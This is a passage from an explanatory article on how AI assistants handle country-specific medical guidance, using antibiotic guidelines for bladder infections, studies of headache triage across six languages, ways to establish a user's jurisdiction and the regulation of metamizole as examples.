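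This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and the developers keep their training text confidential. Public collections of training text offer some support. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, counted American and British variants of the same words, such as different spellings, and found that American forms were more common in all six collections of initial training text they examined. In one widely used collection of web pages, about 75 per cent of the spellings were American. A majority of that size could produce a much stronger default, as in the earlier example of passages about mammograms, but spelling is only a rough proxy for medical content.

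The authors also blame European privacy law, which limits the release of medical records for training. This may weaken models' grasp of European practice, but it cannot directly explain why they don't know the guidelines, which contain no patient data. For some guidelines, restricted access better explains the gap. The UK's Royal College of Radiologists gives full access to its guidelines on choosing scans only to people with an organisational login or a paid subscription. Models may have been trained on less of such documents, however much British text their training data included.

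A model could also learn American advice from European documents. According to *ESR iGuide*, the European Society of Radiology's page on its decision tool for doctors, European radiologists began writing their own guidelines in 2014, based on the American College of Radiology's criteria. Because each vignette compares the American position with only one other, some of the "American" answers may also be the majority view internationally. In those cases, the model would be following consensus, whether or not its developer intended that.

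Later training may strengthen the default to American guidelines. Bazerbachi and colleagues suggest that many of the people who rate models' answers judge them by American rules. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, found a different mechanism in a study of everyday facts. They wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age, and had them translated into 12 languages. Each question had correct answers for 49 combinations of country and language, for a total of 2,156 test items. They put the questions to 32 models without naming a country.

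Some American answers are also correct elsewhere, so the researchers subtracted this overlap:

US bias = share of responses that include the American answer − share expected from overlap

In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50 per cent of responses, against an expected 26 per cent, an average bias of 24 percentage points. The bias of individual models ranged from about 0 to 42 points. Models gave the right local answer but needlessly added the American one in 17.5 per cent of responses, and gave the American answer instead of the local one in 6.5 per cent.

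The researchers found that models had a stronger American bias after training to follow instructions than before it. The trained models also listed more answers per question, and the two increases were closely correlated. Training seems to have taught the models to be helpful by offering several options, with the United States as the usual addition. For a question about scans, an American option listed beside the local one does less harm than an American answer alone, so the added options probably explain only part of the neuroradiology result.

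The American bias was only 5 points on questions about law, but that is little reassurance about medical law. The category had three questions, on jaywalking, paid holiday and pepper spray, and the American answer was also correct for other countries more than half the time. Questions about the drinking age and parental leave, which are also set by law, were in another category, where the bias was 30 points.

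Naming the country did not remove the problem. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that when the question stated the country, more accurate models made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes were American answers. So better models may still need the local document. Bazerbachi and colleagues doubt that developers could afford to recruit enough medical raters from every region, and suggest that countries or hospitals may need their own versions of an assistant with national guidelines built in. Their results from attaching the guidelines support this suggestion whichever explanation is right, as long as someone keeps the documents current and the assistant opens the right one.

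## Antibiotics in four countries: local guidelines that encode local resistance

Giving models the right guideline fixed most of their errors on brain and spine scans. The local guideline matters even more for antibiotics, because it reflects which drugs still work against bacteria in that country.

Doctors usually treat a bladder infection before a laboratory has identified the bacteria, so they need a drug that will probably work. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) causes about 80 per cent of simple bladder infections, according to *Influence of Antimicrobial Resistance on the Course of Symptoms in Female Patients*. The UK Health Security Agency's *Antimicrobial resistance in Escherichia coli (E. coli) bacteriuria* shows that in England, in the three months to September 2026, 28.9 per cent of *E. coli* from urine samples resisted the antibiotic trimethoprim, but only 1.9 per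 cent resisted nitrofurantoin. Both figures are probably lower for a first, simple infection, since doctors are more likely to send a sample when treatment has failed.

### One bladder infection, four recommendations

Suppose a healthy, non-pregnant 30-year-old woman has pain when she urinates but no fever or pain in her side. Her doctor diagnoses an uncomplicated bladder infection and decides to prescribe an antibiotic.

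Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which reviewed its advice in December 2025, prefers nitrofurantoin for uncomplicated urinary tract infections (*Uncomplicated UTI in Adult Non-Pregnant Females*, 2026). NICE does too, but also accepts trimethoprim as a first choice when the risk of resistance is low. In Norway, *Antibiotika og infeksjoner utenfor sykehus* (2023), from the pharmacy journal Norsk Farmaceutisk Tidsskrift, lists nitrofurantoin, trimethoprim and pivmecillinam (a type of penicillin) as first choices. The American advice is the oldest. The Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) last covered uncomplicated infections in 2010, and its 2025 guideline deals with complicated ones (The Hospitalist, *What's New in the 2025 IDSA Updates for Complicated UTIs*). The Clinical Times' *Uncomplicated UTI (cystitis) in women* summarises the older recommendations.

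| | Nitrofurantoin | Trimethoprim | Pivmecillinam | Fosfomycin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | First choice: 100 mg twice a day for 3 days | Only if nitrofurantoin is unsuitable and resistance is unlikely | Absent | Second choice |
| England | First choice: 100 mg twice a day for 3 days | First choice if resistance is unlikely | Second choice | Second choice |
| Norway | First choice: 50 mg three times a day for 3 days | First choice | First choice | Not a first choice |
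| United States | First choice: 100 mg twice a day for 5 days | First choice in combination with sulfamethoxazole, if local resistance is below 20 per cent | On the market only since regulators approved it in 2024 | First choice |

Resistance explains most of the trimethoprim column. The HSE stopped recommending the drug for routine use because resistance is high, especially among older people in residential care. In Norway, FHI's *NORM og NORM-VET*, the national surveillance report for 2024, calls resistance "still a limited problem" and gives low antibiotic use as one reason. In the United States, the share of outpatients' *E. coli* that resisted trimethoprim with sulfamethoxazole rose from 17.9 per cent in 2000 to 24.2 per cent in 2010, according to *Nitrofurantoin treatment and prophylaxis for recurrent urinary tract infections in women*. The 2010 figure is above the IDSA's limit of 20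 per cent, but a doctor in a town with 12 per cent resistance could still prescribe the combination.

Guidance on pivmecillinam differs because of regulatory approval rather than local resistance. Doctors outside the United States have used the drug for more than four decades, but the American regulator approved it only in 2024, as Elliott and Chan (2024) reported in *Pivmecillinam Tablets (Pivya)*. Hawkins, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *New Perspectives on Antimicrobial Agents*, cite a study of American urine samples from 2017 to 2020 in which the drug worked in the laboratory against about 95 per cent of the bacteria. American laboratories still have no approved test for resistance to it, so doctors can use it only before they know which bacteria they are treating.

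Fosfomycin is a first choice in the United States but a second choice in Ireland. Many Irish bacteria that resist several other drugs are still sensitive to it, and the HSE restricts its use to keep it that way. An assistant that suggested fosfomycin to the Irish woman would probably do her no harm, but giving thousands of people the same answer would undermine the policy. Local antibiotic rules protect other patients as well as the one asking, which is another reason to follow them.

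### The parts that bacteria do not explain

Course length depends little on local bacteria. Kashouris, Joseph and Lewis (2023), in *Nitrofurantoin*, compared advice on the drug in 27 guidelines and found courses of three to seven days. The total dose per course was 450 mg in Norway and Finland, 1,000 mg in the United States and 2,800 mg in Brazil. The French guideline did not recommend nitrofurantoin, because of its toxicity.

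NICE and the Norwegian Directorate of Health both support their three-day courses with a review that found three days of antibiotics as effective as five. But Kashouris and colleagues point out that almost all the three-day courses in that review used quinolones, a different class of antibiotic, and that none of its trials gave nitrofurantoin for less than seven days. In Dutch prescription records from the 1990s, 18.9 per cent of patients on three-day courses needed another antibiotic within a month, compared with 13.1 per cent on five-day courses, which suggests that three days may be too short. These patients were not randomly assigned, so the gap may partly reflect who received the shorter course. A trial in Oxford, due to finish in August 2025, was designed to compare courses of one to five days.

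The assistant should still recommend the three-day course to the Irish woman, because her doctor will prescribe it and the evidence for a longer one is also thin. But it shouldn't tell her that three days suits Irish bacteria. If she is still in pain when she finishes the tablets, it could mention that many other countries recommend five days and suggest that she ask her doctor about more treatment. The HSE allows five days when the response is poor.

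National guidance can also be too broad. The HSE warns that resistance varies substantially within Ireland, and *Influence of Antimicrobial Resistance on the Course of Symptoms in Female Patients* cites research from the Cork area that found high resistance to several drugs in the Irish guideline. An assistant that looks up resistance itself can also choose a misleading statistic. *Resistance to empirical antibiotics in urinary tract infections caused by Enterobacterales* found that 8.8 per cent of samples in the East of England resisted nitrofurantoin, over four times the UKHSA figure. That percentage covers a whole family of bacteria, some naturally less sensitive to the drug, in patients with an average age of 66. For a healthy woman of 30, the *E. coli* figure is the better guide.

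### The WHO's antibiotic book

An assistant that follows international consensus would naturally use the WHO's AWaRe antibiotic book, published in 2022. The book gives drugs, doses and durations for common infections and sorts antibiotics into three groups. Access antibiotics are suitable first or second choices for common infections and are less likely to promote resistance. Watch antibiotics are more likely to promote it, and doctors should keep Reserve antibiotics for infections that resist other drugs.

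For a simple bladder infection, the WHO's antibiotic book lists nitrofurantoin, trimethoprim with or without sulfamethoxazole, and co-amoxiclav (amoxicillin with clavulanic acid). Ireland's HSE advises against co-amoxiclav when a drug that acts mainly in the bladder would do, because resistance to it is high in Ireland. An assistant that chose co-amoxiclav from the WHO's list would therefore be giving poor advice in Ireland, even though it was following international guidance.

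The groups do not solve this problem, because they describe a drug's general properties and not its chance of working in a particular place. UKHSA's British version of the groups puts trimethoprim in Access, even though more than a quarter of the English samples are resistant to it. The WHO book is more useful in countries without their own antibiotic guideline, or when an assistant cannot find the local one.

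### Six models that knew the country

*GP or ChatGPT* (Nguyen, Amin and colleagues, 2025, *Journal of Antimicrobial Chemotherapy*) tested whether models could apply these national rules. Four general practitioners (GPs), one each from Ireland, the UK, the United States and Norway, and six models answered 24 vignettes about common infections, from sore throats to pneumonia. Twelve of the vignettes called for an antibiotic. The researchers told the models the patient's country, except in the American comparison, where they used versions without a country. All the questions were in English. The researchers compared every answer with the relevant national guideline.

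The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the six models, in per cent.

| | United States | UK | Ireland | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 92–100 | 92–100 | 88–100 | 96 |
| Whether to prescribe | 88–100 | 88–100 | 83–100 | 92–96 |
| Choice of antibiotic | 50–100 | 50–100 | 58–100 | 50–67 |
| Dose and duration | 0–75 | 8–92 | 0–50 | 0–17 |
| Correct guideline cited | 29–100 | 4–96 | 4–54 | 0–13 |

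The models did well on questions with much the same answer everywhere but badly on those that depend on the country. For Norway, every model chose the right antibiotic at least half the time, but none got the dose and duration right in more than 17 per cent of cases. The percentages suggest that the researchers scored dose and duration on the 12 vignettes that needed an antibiotic, so the best result was probably two out of 12.

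Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better for the UK than for Norway. For the UK, it chose the right drug every time, gave the right dose and duration in 92 per cent of cases, and cited the correct guideline, also in 92 per cent. The corresponding figures for Norway were 50, 8 and 8 per cent.

Ireland publishes its guideline in English, but the models still cited it far less reliably than the British one, so language alone cannot explain the gap. A more likely explanation is that the web contains much more text about NICE's recommendations than about the HSE's. Nguyen and colleagues also suspect the training text. Other tests have found models naming the wrong guideline.

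The researchers checked for invented content with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, and concluded that the models were not hallucinating. But BERTScore is a poor check on prescriptions, because "three days" and "five days" are very similar as text even though only one matches the guideline. The researchers still needed people to compare the treatments with the guidelines.

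The paper dates the tests to August 2025, but the journal published it in March 2025, so the year should presumably be 2024. The doctors' average score is 74 per cent in the abstract but 79 per cent in the main text. The abstract appears to be right, because the four doctors' individual scores of 83, 67, 76 and 69 average 74.

The doctors are also a weak baseline. One GP cannot represent a country, and each GP's score on choosing an antibiotic seems to rest on only 12 cases. These scores ranged from 58 to 92 per cent, which may reflect the GPs' individual habits more than differences between health systems. On dose and duration, three of the four GPs scored 50 per cent, so the data don't fully support the paper's conclusion that GPs "remain best placed" to prescribe the right dose and duration. The differences in each model's results between countries are better evidence, because the vignettes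 stayed the same.

The models tested, which included GPT-4o and the smallest version of Llama 3.1, are now outdated. Today's assistants are far more capable and can often search for a guideline. Better recall of guidelines would not be enough, because guidelines change. Tidende's *Tilrår kortare antibiotikakurar for å førebyggje resistens* (2025) reported that in April 2025 Norway cut its standard antibiotic courses for pneumonia and flare-ups of chronic lung disease from seven days to five. Both conditions appear in the vignettes, so an answer that was correct in the original test could be wrong now.

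### The right drug and the wrong prescription

An assistant can name the right drug and still give advice that is wrong locally. If it gave the Norwegian woman the American prescription for nitrofurantoin, she would take more than twice the Norwegian amount. Irish pharmacies sell two forms of nitrofurantoin, one taken as 50 mg four times a day and the other as 100 mg twice a day, so the HSE asks doctors to specify the form on the prescription. The kidney function threshold also varies. NICE recommends nitrofurantoin as a routine choice only at a filtration rate of 45 or above, while the HSE rules it out below 30 and advises caution in milder impairment.

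A search can also return the wrong local document. Norway's centre for antibiotics in primary care, Antibiotikasenteret for primærmedisin, publishes a short guide for nursing homes. An older edition, *Kortversjon sykehjem*, recommends three days of treatment for a bladder infection, while the newer *Kortversjon for sykehjem* (2025) recommends five. An assistant that used the older edition would give outdated advice about a nursing home resident. Applying the newer one to a healthy woman of 30 would also be wrong, because three days is enough for her according to *Urinveisinfeksjon hos kvinner*, from the Norwegian health site NHI.no. Before using a document, the assistant should check its date and which patients it covers.

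### When the assistant cannot find the local guideline

The assistant should say it hasn't found the guideline and should never cite one it hasn't opened. It can still help with the parts that vary little between countries, such as the likely diagnosis, whether an antibiotic is usually necessary and which symptoms need urgent care. For the dose and duration, it should refer a clinician to the local formulary, pharmacist or hospital laboratory. If it offers the WHO's regimen or another country's as a starting point, it should name the source.

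A doctor in Bergen might receive this reply:

> I couldn't open the current Norwegian guideline, so could you please check the dose and duration there before you prescribe? Nitrofurantoin, pivmecillinam and trimethoprim are the usual first choices in Norway. The 2022 guideline gave nitrofurantoin as 50 mg three times a day for three days. Has she had a urine culture or taken antibiotics recently, and is her kidney function normal?

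The questions at the end matter because a recent culture is better evidence about this patient's bacteria than any national average. If she might have a kidney infection or sepsis, the assistant should tell the doctor to follow the hospital's emergency protocol and not wait for a better search result.

A patient needs a simpler answer, usually without a dose. The assistant can tell her to see a doctor or pharmacist, suggest paracetamol for the pain, and warn her to get help quickly if she develops a fever or pain in her side, or if she might be pregnant. If she already has a prescription, the assistant shouldn't call it too short or too weak because a foreign guideline differs. It should suggest taking it as prescribed and contacting her doctor if she feels worse or hasn't started to improve after 48 hours.

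## Headache triage in six languages: how an assistant guesses the country

In most of the antibiotic tests, the researchers told the models the patient's country. Real users often leave this out, so an assistant has to rely on clues such as the language of the question. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) measured how much language affects triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs care and where to get it.

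### The same symptoms, different advice

Wong's invented patient is 38 and has had a headache for two weeks, which painkillers don't relieve. The patient also has increasingly blurred vision, occasional spots before the eyes and nausea in the mornings. A tension headache could explain some of this, but so could raised pressure inside the skull, which can be dangerous.

Wong wrote the description in six languages and sent each version 30 times to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google released in May 2026. The model had to rate the severity from 1 to 10 and choose between the emergency room (ER), a doctor's appointment and self-care. Wong then repeated the test, adding a sentence in the same language as the rest to tell the model to assume the patient was in the United States.

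| Language | Average severity, no location | Sent to the ER, no location | Sent to the ER, US location |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 8.0 | 0% | 47% |

The severity scores were nearly identical, and English had the lowest score even though it tied for the highest ER rate. The gap between ER rates of 0 and 30 per cent is too large to attribute to chance, but 30 runs are too few to show whether the Chinese or Spanish rate differs from either extreme. The model's written reasoning described the same medical concerns in every language and did not mention a country, so a user could not have noticed that the model was assuming one.

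Wong concludes that the model infers a country from the language and then applies that country's habits. In Wong's view, Japanese suggests Japan, where patients usually go to a clinic first, and English suggests the United States, where doctors send people to the ER partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### What the controls rule out

The US location raised the rate of ER recommendations in Japanese from 0 to 47 per cent, so the model was able to recommend the ER to someone writing in Japanese. The English rate rose by only 10 points, which could be chance. We would expect a small change if the model already associated English with the United States.

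Wong also kept the English text but added a location. The model recommended the ER in 2 of 30 runs for a patient in Tokyo and in none for a patient in Mumbai, compared with 9 when the prompt gave no location. English wording alone therefore cannot explain the original rate. The evidence is stronger for Mumbai, because chance alone would produce a gap as large as Tokyo's about one time in 25.

For the last control, the model translated the Japanese description into English and then assessed the translation. It recommended the ER in 11 of 30 runs, close to the rate for the original English, so the Japanese version probably hadn't left out a symptom. But the translation may have made the symptoms sound more serious, or the model may be more reluctant to recommend the ER when it reads Japanese.

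### Where the explanation falls short

Stating the country widened the gap between the highest and lowest rates from 30 percentage points to 57. If language mattered only as a clue to the country, the rates should have become roughly equal. Wong's account fits Japanese fairly well, because the Japanese rate with a US location was close to the English one. But it does not explain why the model sent a patient in the United States to the ER 40 per cent of the time in English and 97 per cent of the time in Chinese.

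The model may have treated a Chinese speaker in the United States as a newcomer with no regular doctor, for whom the ER is the quickest option. Or a sentence about the United States may affect the answer more in a Chinese prompt because it is unexpected there. Wong did not test either idea. A useful further control would state the matching country, such as China in the Chinese prompt, and use several wordings in each language. Each language had only one wording, so the 30 runs measure how much the model's answers to a single text vary, not how much phrasing matters.

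An experiment on depression separated the effects of language and country more clearly, and language changed the advice even when the country was fixed. Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, gave two models a message from a friend who had no energy and could not concentrate. They varied the language (English or Chinese) and the country (the United States or China) independently, and asked how likely the model would be to recommend a therapist, from 0 to 100. ChatGPT-4o averaged 81 in English and 72 in Chinese, and the country made no significant difference. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 70 in English and 46 in Chinese, with a smaller effect from the country. The models were imitating people from each culture, though, so the result may not apply directly to triage.

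A low ER rate in Japanese may also be an error. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, on Japanese descriptions of symptoms. In urgent cases, at least 99.7 per cent of its answers recommended less care than the minimum in a benchmark that drew on Japanese emergency research. For a sudden, severe headache, it usually recommended self-care. The prompts asked the model to act as a layperson, which may have made it less cautious. But no Japanese custom would justify that answer. The city of Kameyama tells adults to call an ambulance without hesitation for a sudden severe headache, a missing part of the visual field or sudden double vision.

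Wong had no doctors assess the case, so the experiment cannot show which language received the best advice. The options for action were also imprecise, because "doctor's appointment" could mean this afternoon or next month. Other triage studies have used a clinical standard. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a test of ChatGPT Health in which three physicians independently set the right level of care for 60 cases. The assistant recommended too low a level in 52 per cent of emergencies and too high a level in 65 per cent of non-urgent cases. With a similar standard for each country, Wong could have distinguished sensible local advice from dangerous advice.

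### How much a language reveals

Wong tested one model, but others also use language as a clue to the country. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) asked seven American and Chinese models 60 questions about public rules and services, including healthcare, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed the United States in 75 per cent of their answers to English questions and China in 53 per cent of their answers to Chinese questions. All seven models showed the same pattern.

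In the neuroradiology experiment, by contrast, models mostly gave American recommendations, even for questions in French. The two results are compatible, because a model can associate Chinese with China's public institutions and still be unable to give a French medical society's recommendations on brain scans.

Even a model that knew every country's guidance could not identify the country from the language alone. French, for example, is an official language in 29 countries. In the study of everyday facts described earlier, Mor-Lan and colleagues also found that models favour the larger or richer countries that share a language. In Spanish, answers for Spain, Mexico and Argentina appeared more often than expected, and those for Honduras and Bolivia less often. One model answered a Spanish question about the emergency number with 911, which works in Mexico, but Spain's number is 112. English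 has the same problem. In Singapore, the public healthcare group SingHealth advises people to see a GP about a headache with blurred vision or nausea, and to go to an emergency department for signs such as slurred speech, weak limbs or seizures.

Sometimes, however, language is the only clue to the country. *PersianMedQA* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) tested 41 models on questions from Iranian medical exams, in Persian and in English translation. Depending on the model, 3 to 10 per cent of the questions were answered correctly only in Persian. One question asked how to prevent tetanus in a 13-year-old bitten by a dog. In Persian, a model chose a vaccine plus an antibody injection, which was correct under Iranian guidance. In English, it chose the vaccine alone, which Western guidelines often recommend if the child has had all the routine doses.

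Translation removed a hint that the exam was Iranian, but also changed the meaning of some medical terms. The 3 to 10 per cent therefore includes translation errors, and Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues don't say how many of the questions depended on Iranian practice. Most models still scored higher in English overall. The hint that helps in an Iranian exam would mislead an assistant if a Persian-speaking family in Hamburg asked about the same bite.

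Medical professionals disagree about whether the answer should change with the language. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States. Among medical professionals, 65 per cent in Germany wanted the same answer in every language, compared with 43 per cent in the United States. Respondents could choose only between saying that language should not affect the answer and saying that the answer should reflect the culture of the language. They could not choose Wong's recommendation, that the assistant base how it communicates on the language and what it advises on the patient's location. That option suits medical guidance better, because care follows local rules whatever language the patient speaks.

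### Five ways to establish the jurisdiction

To identify the country where a user receives care, an assistant can use a location the user mentions, the country in the account settings, the device's IP address, the user's language, or the answer to a direct question. This is difficult when people receive care in a different country from the one their records or language suggest.

| | Traveller | Migrant | Person near a border | Person planning care abroad |
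|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location the user mentions | Right if it is the current one | Usually right | May be home when the doctor is across the border | May be home and not the destination |
| Account settings | Home country | Often the old country | Home, even if the doctor is across the border | Home country |
| Network address | May show the home country if the phone is roaming | Usually right | May show the neighbouring country | Home country |
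| Language | Often wrong | Often wrong | Both sides may share it | Says little about the destination |
| Direct question | Right if it asks about now | Right | Right if it asks where the care will be | Right if it asks where the care will be |

No automatic method can guess the right country for someone in Leeds who is planning an operation in Istanbul, because every signal points to the United Kingdom. Such methods also fail for a woman in Toronto who asks about her father's symptoms in Manila. The assistant should ask where the patient will receive care rather than where the user is from. Sometimes it needs to consider two countries. A German tourist who runs out of tablets in Japan needs to know what the doctor at home prescribed and what Japanese pharmacies can supply.

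Automatic methods also give users less privacy than a direct question does. A network address reveals an approximate location without the user choosing to share it, and that location can be wrong if they use a virtual private network. Account settings link a stored location to every health question the user asks. If the care they ask about is illegal where they live, that record could put them in legal danger. A direct question lets the user decide what to reveal. The assistant usually needs only the country, or the state or province where rules differ within a country.

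Giving the model a location can also affect answers that have nothing to do with place. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) added a country to the user's profile, the developer's instructions or both, and gave five models open-ended requests unrelated to geography. One model given Kiribati as the location wrote about a tide in Kiribati when asked for a metaphor about time. The models mentioned the country in 9 to 22 per cent of answers when it was in the profile, and almost never when they were given no location. Llama 3.1-8B mentioned it in 32 per cent of answers when it was in both the profile and the instructions.

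Even putting the word "Unknown" in the location field raised Llama's rate from 0.04 per cent to between 0.5 and 2.9 per cent, and some answers treated "Unknown" as a real place. Col and Chan did not test medical questions, and they counted only explicit place names, so their results can't show whether a profile would change advice about a headache. But the results are a good reason to leave the field out when the location is missing. A developer could also keep the location out of the prompt and let the assistant look it up only when a question depends on it, since some answers, such as an explanation of how a drug works, should be the same in every country.

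### Whose rules apply when care crosses a border

Regulators have faced a similar problem with telemedicine, in which a doctor treats a patient remotely. In the United States, states generally treat the care as taking place where the patient is, so a doctor in Ohio usually needs permission from Florida to treat someone there by video. But the European Union's Directive 2011/24 on cross-border healthcare treats telemedicine as taking place in the country where the provider is established.

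The EU's Court of Justice set limits on that rule in September 2025. The working paper *Cross-border telemedicine* discusses the case, which involved an Austrian dentist who worked with a German supplier of teeth aligners. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the court defined telemedicine as care that a provider in another member state delivers remotely, entirely through communication technology. Remote services can qualify even when they are part of a larger treatment. ZWP online's *Telemedicine without borders?* explains that face-to-face treatment follows the law of the country where it takes place. One course of treatment can therefore fall under two countries' rules.

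These rules determine who may practise and under which professional standards, not which clinical guideline an assistant should use, and a general assistant is not usually a healthcare provider. Still, the American approach is the better model for an assistant's advice. If an assistant followed the rules of its developer's home country, most users worldwide would get American or Chinese guidance, even though their ambulance and pharmacy are local. The European rule matters when the user is a clinician. A German doctor who treats a patient in Austria by video may have to meet German professional standards while prescribing a drug that an Austrian pharmacy must be able to supply, so an assistant helping that doctor needs to know both locations.

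### When to ask and when to advise first

Wang and Suresh recommend that an assistant ask for the location when a question depends on local rules, or state at the start which country its answer covers. They also warn that frequent questions burden users, particularly newcomers who don't yet know the local terms. An assistant can reduce this burden by asking only when the next steps would differ between the likely countries. If the user has already given a good clue, it can say "Assuming you'll be treated in Ireland" and continue, leaving the user free to correct it.

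Asking first which country the user is in makes sense when the answer depends on it and a short delay does no harm. This is true of the starting age for mammograms and usually of the antibiotic dose for a mild infection. When Wang and Suresh told models to give only one answer, the share of responses that assumed a single country rose from 37 to 76 per cent for the American models and from 44 to 72 per cent for the Chinese ones. Developers who tell an assistant to keep answers short should therefore still let it ask where the user is.

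When symptoms could be dangerous, the assistant should advise first. Most of what Wong's patient needs to hear does not depend on the country:

> Please see a doctor today. A headache that has lasted two weeks, with blurred vision and morning sickness, can be a sign of raised pressure in the head. If you can't get an appointment today, go to an emergency department. Call an ambulance if the pain suddenly becomes severe, you lose part of your vision, you have a seizure, or you become confused or weak on one side. Which country are you in? I can help you find the right service.

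In this reply, the assistant tells the patient how soon to get help but doesn't specify a clinic or a hospital. A patient in Singapore could start with a GP, while one in the United States who cannot get a same-day appointment would go to the ER. The assistant asks about location last, so a patient who stops reading early has already seen the urgent advice. The question is still useful because a tourist may not know the local emergency number.

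## Metamizole: a painkiller sold in some countries and banned in others

Metamizole, also known as dipyrone, treats severe pain and high fever. German doctors prescribe it to more than five million people a year, and Brazilian pharmacies sell it over the counter. Pharmacies in the United States, Britain and Sweden do not stock it because it can cause agranulocytosis, a sudden loss of the white blood cells that fight bacteria. This side effect is rare but can be fatal, and regulators disagree about whether the drug is worth the risk.

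### A century of different decisions

Metamizole has been sold in Europe since 1922 and linked to agranulocytosis since the 1940s, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2024). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew approval of the drug in 1977. Metamizole is also on the FDA's *List of Drug Products That Have Been Withdrawn or Removed* (1999), so American pharmacists may not prepare it themselves. Canada has no authorised product either, but the Government of Canada's *Food and Drug Regulations* (2006) required oral and injectable forms to carry a warning of fatal agranulocytosis on the label, rather than banning the drug outright.

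Eighteen European countries authorise metamizole, and Germany and Spain account for about 70 per cent of the recorded use. Hungary, Poland and Bulgaria allow pharmacies to sell it without a prescription. In the Netherlands, only pain specialists may prescribe it.

Finland prompted the latest European review. From 2011 to 2015, its regulator received 20 reports of agranulocytosis or serious loss of white cells, two of them fatal, in patients taking Litalgin, the country's only metamizole product. In 2017 the regulator stopped sales of large packs and introduced a warning card for patients, but 12 more reports followed. It added boxed warnings in 2021 and received another seven reports, including one death. The manufacturer then decided that the risk outweighed the benefit and moved to withdraw the drug, and in June 2024 Finland asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to review metamizole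 across the EU.

The EMA's safety committee concluded that the drug's benefits still outweighed the risks in its authorised uses. It had no new evidence against the drug's effectiveness and considered agranulocytosis rare. Some national leaflets said that the risk rose after a week of treatment, but in newer evidence 30 to 50 per cent of reactions appeared within the first week. The committee therefore removed that statement and strengthened the warnings. It also ended routine blood counts, because white cells can fall so abruptly that a scheduled test misses the reaction.

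Eleven committee members disagreed, judging that the drug's risks outweighed its benefits. They argued that other painkillers were available, that nobody could predict who would react, and that Finland had already tried similar warnings without success. Five were independent experts. The other six represented countries where the drug is not on sale, so national experience may have influenced the vote. A twelfth member, from the Netherlands, wanted to restrict oral metamizole to prescriptions by hospital pain specialists, much like the Dutch rules.

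The European Commission made the changes legally binding in November 2024, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Measures to minimise serious outcomes of known side effect with painkiller metamizole* (2024). The Egyptian Drug Authority has relayed the advice to stop routine blood counts. Qué!'s *Nolotil* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Spain still authorised metamizole with warnings, while the United Kingdom did not allow its sale.

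### How the reaction develops

Neutrophils are the first white blood cells to attack bacteria. A healthy adult has roughly 2 to 7 billion of them per litre of blood. In agranulocytosis the count falls below 0.5 billion, and in most patients below 0.1 billion, so an ordinary throat infection can spread to the blood.

Researchers do not agree on how metamizole causes this. The drug or one of its breakdown products may lead the immune system to attack neutrophils, or a breakdown product may poison the cells that develop into them. The reaction does not depend on the dose and can occur in someone who has taken the drug before without trouble. It typically begins 7 to 14 days after the first dose.

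The reaction can also begin after the last dose. Of 571 European reports with usable dates, 180 involved patients who became ill after they had stopped taking metamizole, typically three days later. Another 172 involved patients who kept taking it after the reaction had begun, also for a median of three days. Earlier recognition could have shortened that exposure, which supports the committee's emphasis on warning signs. But the dissenting members point out that symptoms may not appear until an infection has started, and that a patient who takes the drug for a fever may not notice a new cause of fever.

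### Estimates that differ by a factor of 88

The EMA collected estimates in several units. The table converts them to cases per million prescriptions, users or weeks of use, so the rates are not all directly comparable.

| Population | Published estimate | Cases per million |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, reported cases, 2015–2017 | About 44 a year for at least 5.5 million prescriptions | 7.9 prescriptions |
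| Germany, insurance records, 2010–2013 | 1 in 1,602 prescriptions | 624 prescriptions |
| Sweden, study from 2002 | 1 in 1,439 prescriptions | 695 prescriptions |
| Sweden, study from 1973 | 1 in 3,000 users | 333 users |
| Spain, 444,972 new users | 8.52 per 10 million weeks of use | 0.85 weeks of use |
| Poland, 1997–2001 | 0.2 per million days of use | 1.4 weeks of use |
| Europe and Israel, 1980s | 1 in 1.1 million weeks of use | 0.91 weeks of use |

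The highest estimate per prescription is 88 times the lowest. If 10 per cent of cases are fatal, as in European reports from 2014 to 2024, the two estimates imply about 70 and 0.8 deaths per million prescriptions. Metamizole looks like a reasonable choice for severe pain at the lower rate, but it is hard to justify at the higher one when a safer drug would do.

Much of the spread probably comes from how researchers count. The two German estimates differ by a factor of 79. The lower one relies on reported cases, and doctors do not report every side effect. The higher one relies on insurance diagnoses, which could include cases with another cause. Rates per week are also hard to compare with rates per prescription. If every Spanish prescription lasted two weeks, the Spanish rate would be about 1.7 per million prescriptions, but the risk may vary from week to week.

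Differences in reporting may also affect comparisons between countries. The EMA received 535 reports from Germany for about 10 million patient-years of use (54 per million) and 474 from Spain for 3.16 million (150 per million). The comparison is rough because the reports include combination products and the usage figures don't. Spain's rate may be higher because doctors there report more cases, patients there have more reactions, or both.

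The EMA could not determine how much of the variation comes from study methods, how people use the drug, or real differences between populations, so it declined to give a single estimate for Europe.

### The painkillers people would take instead

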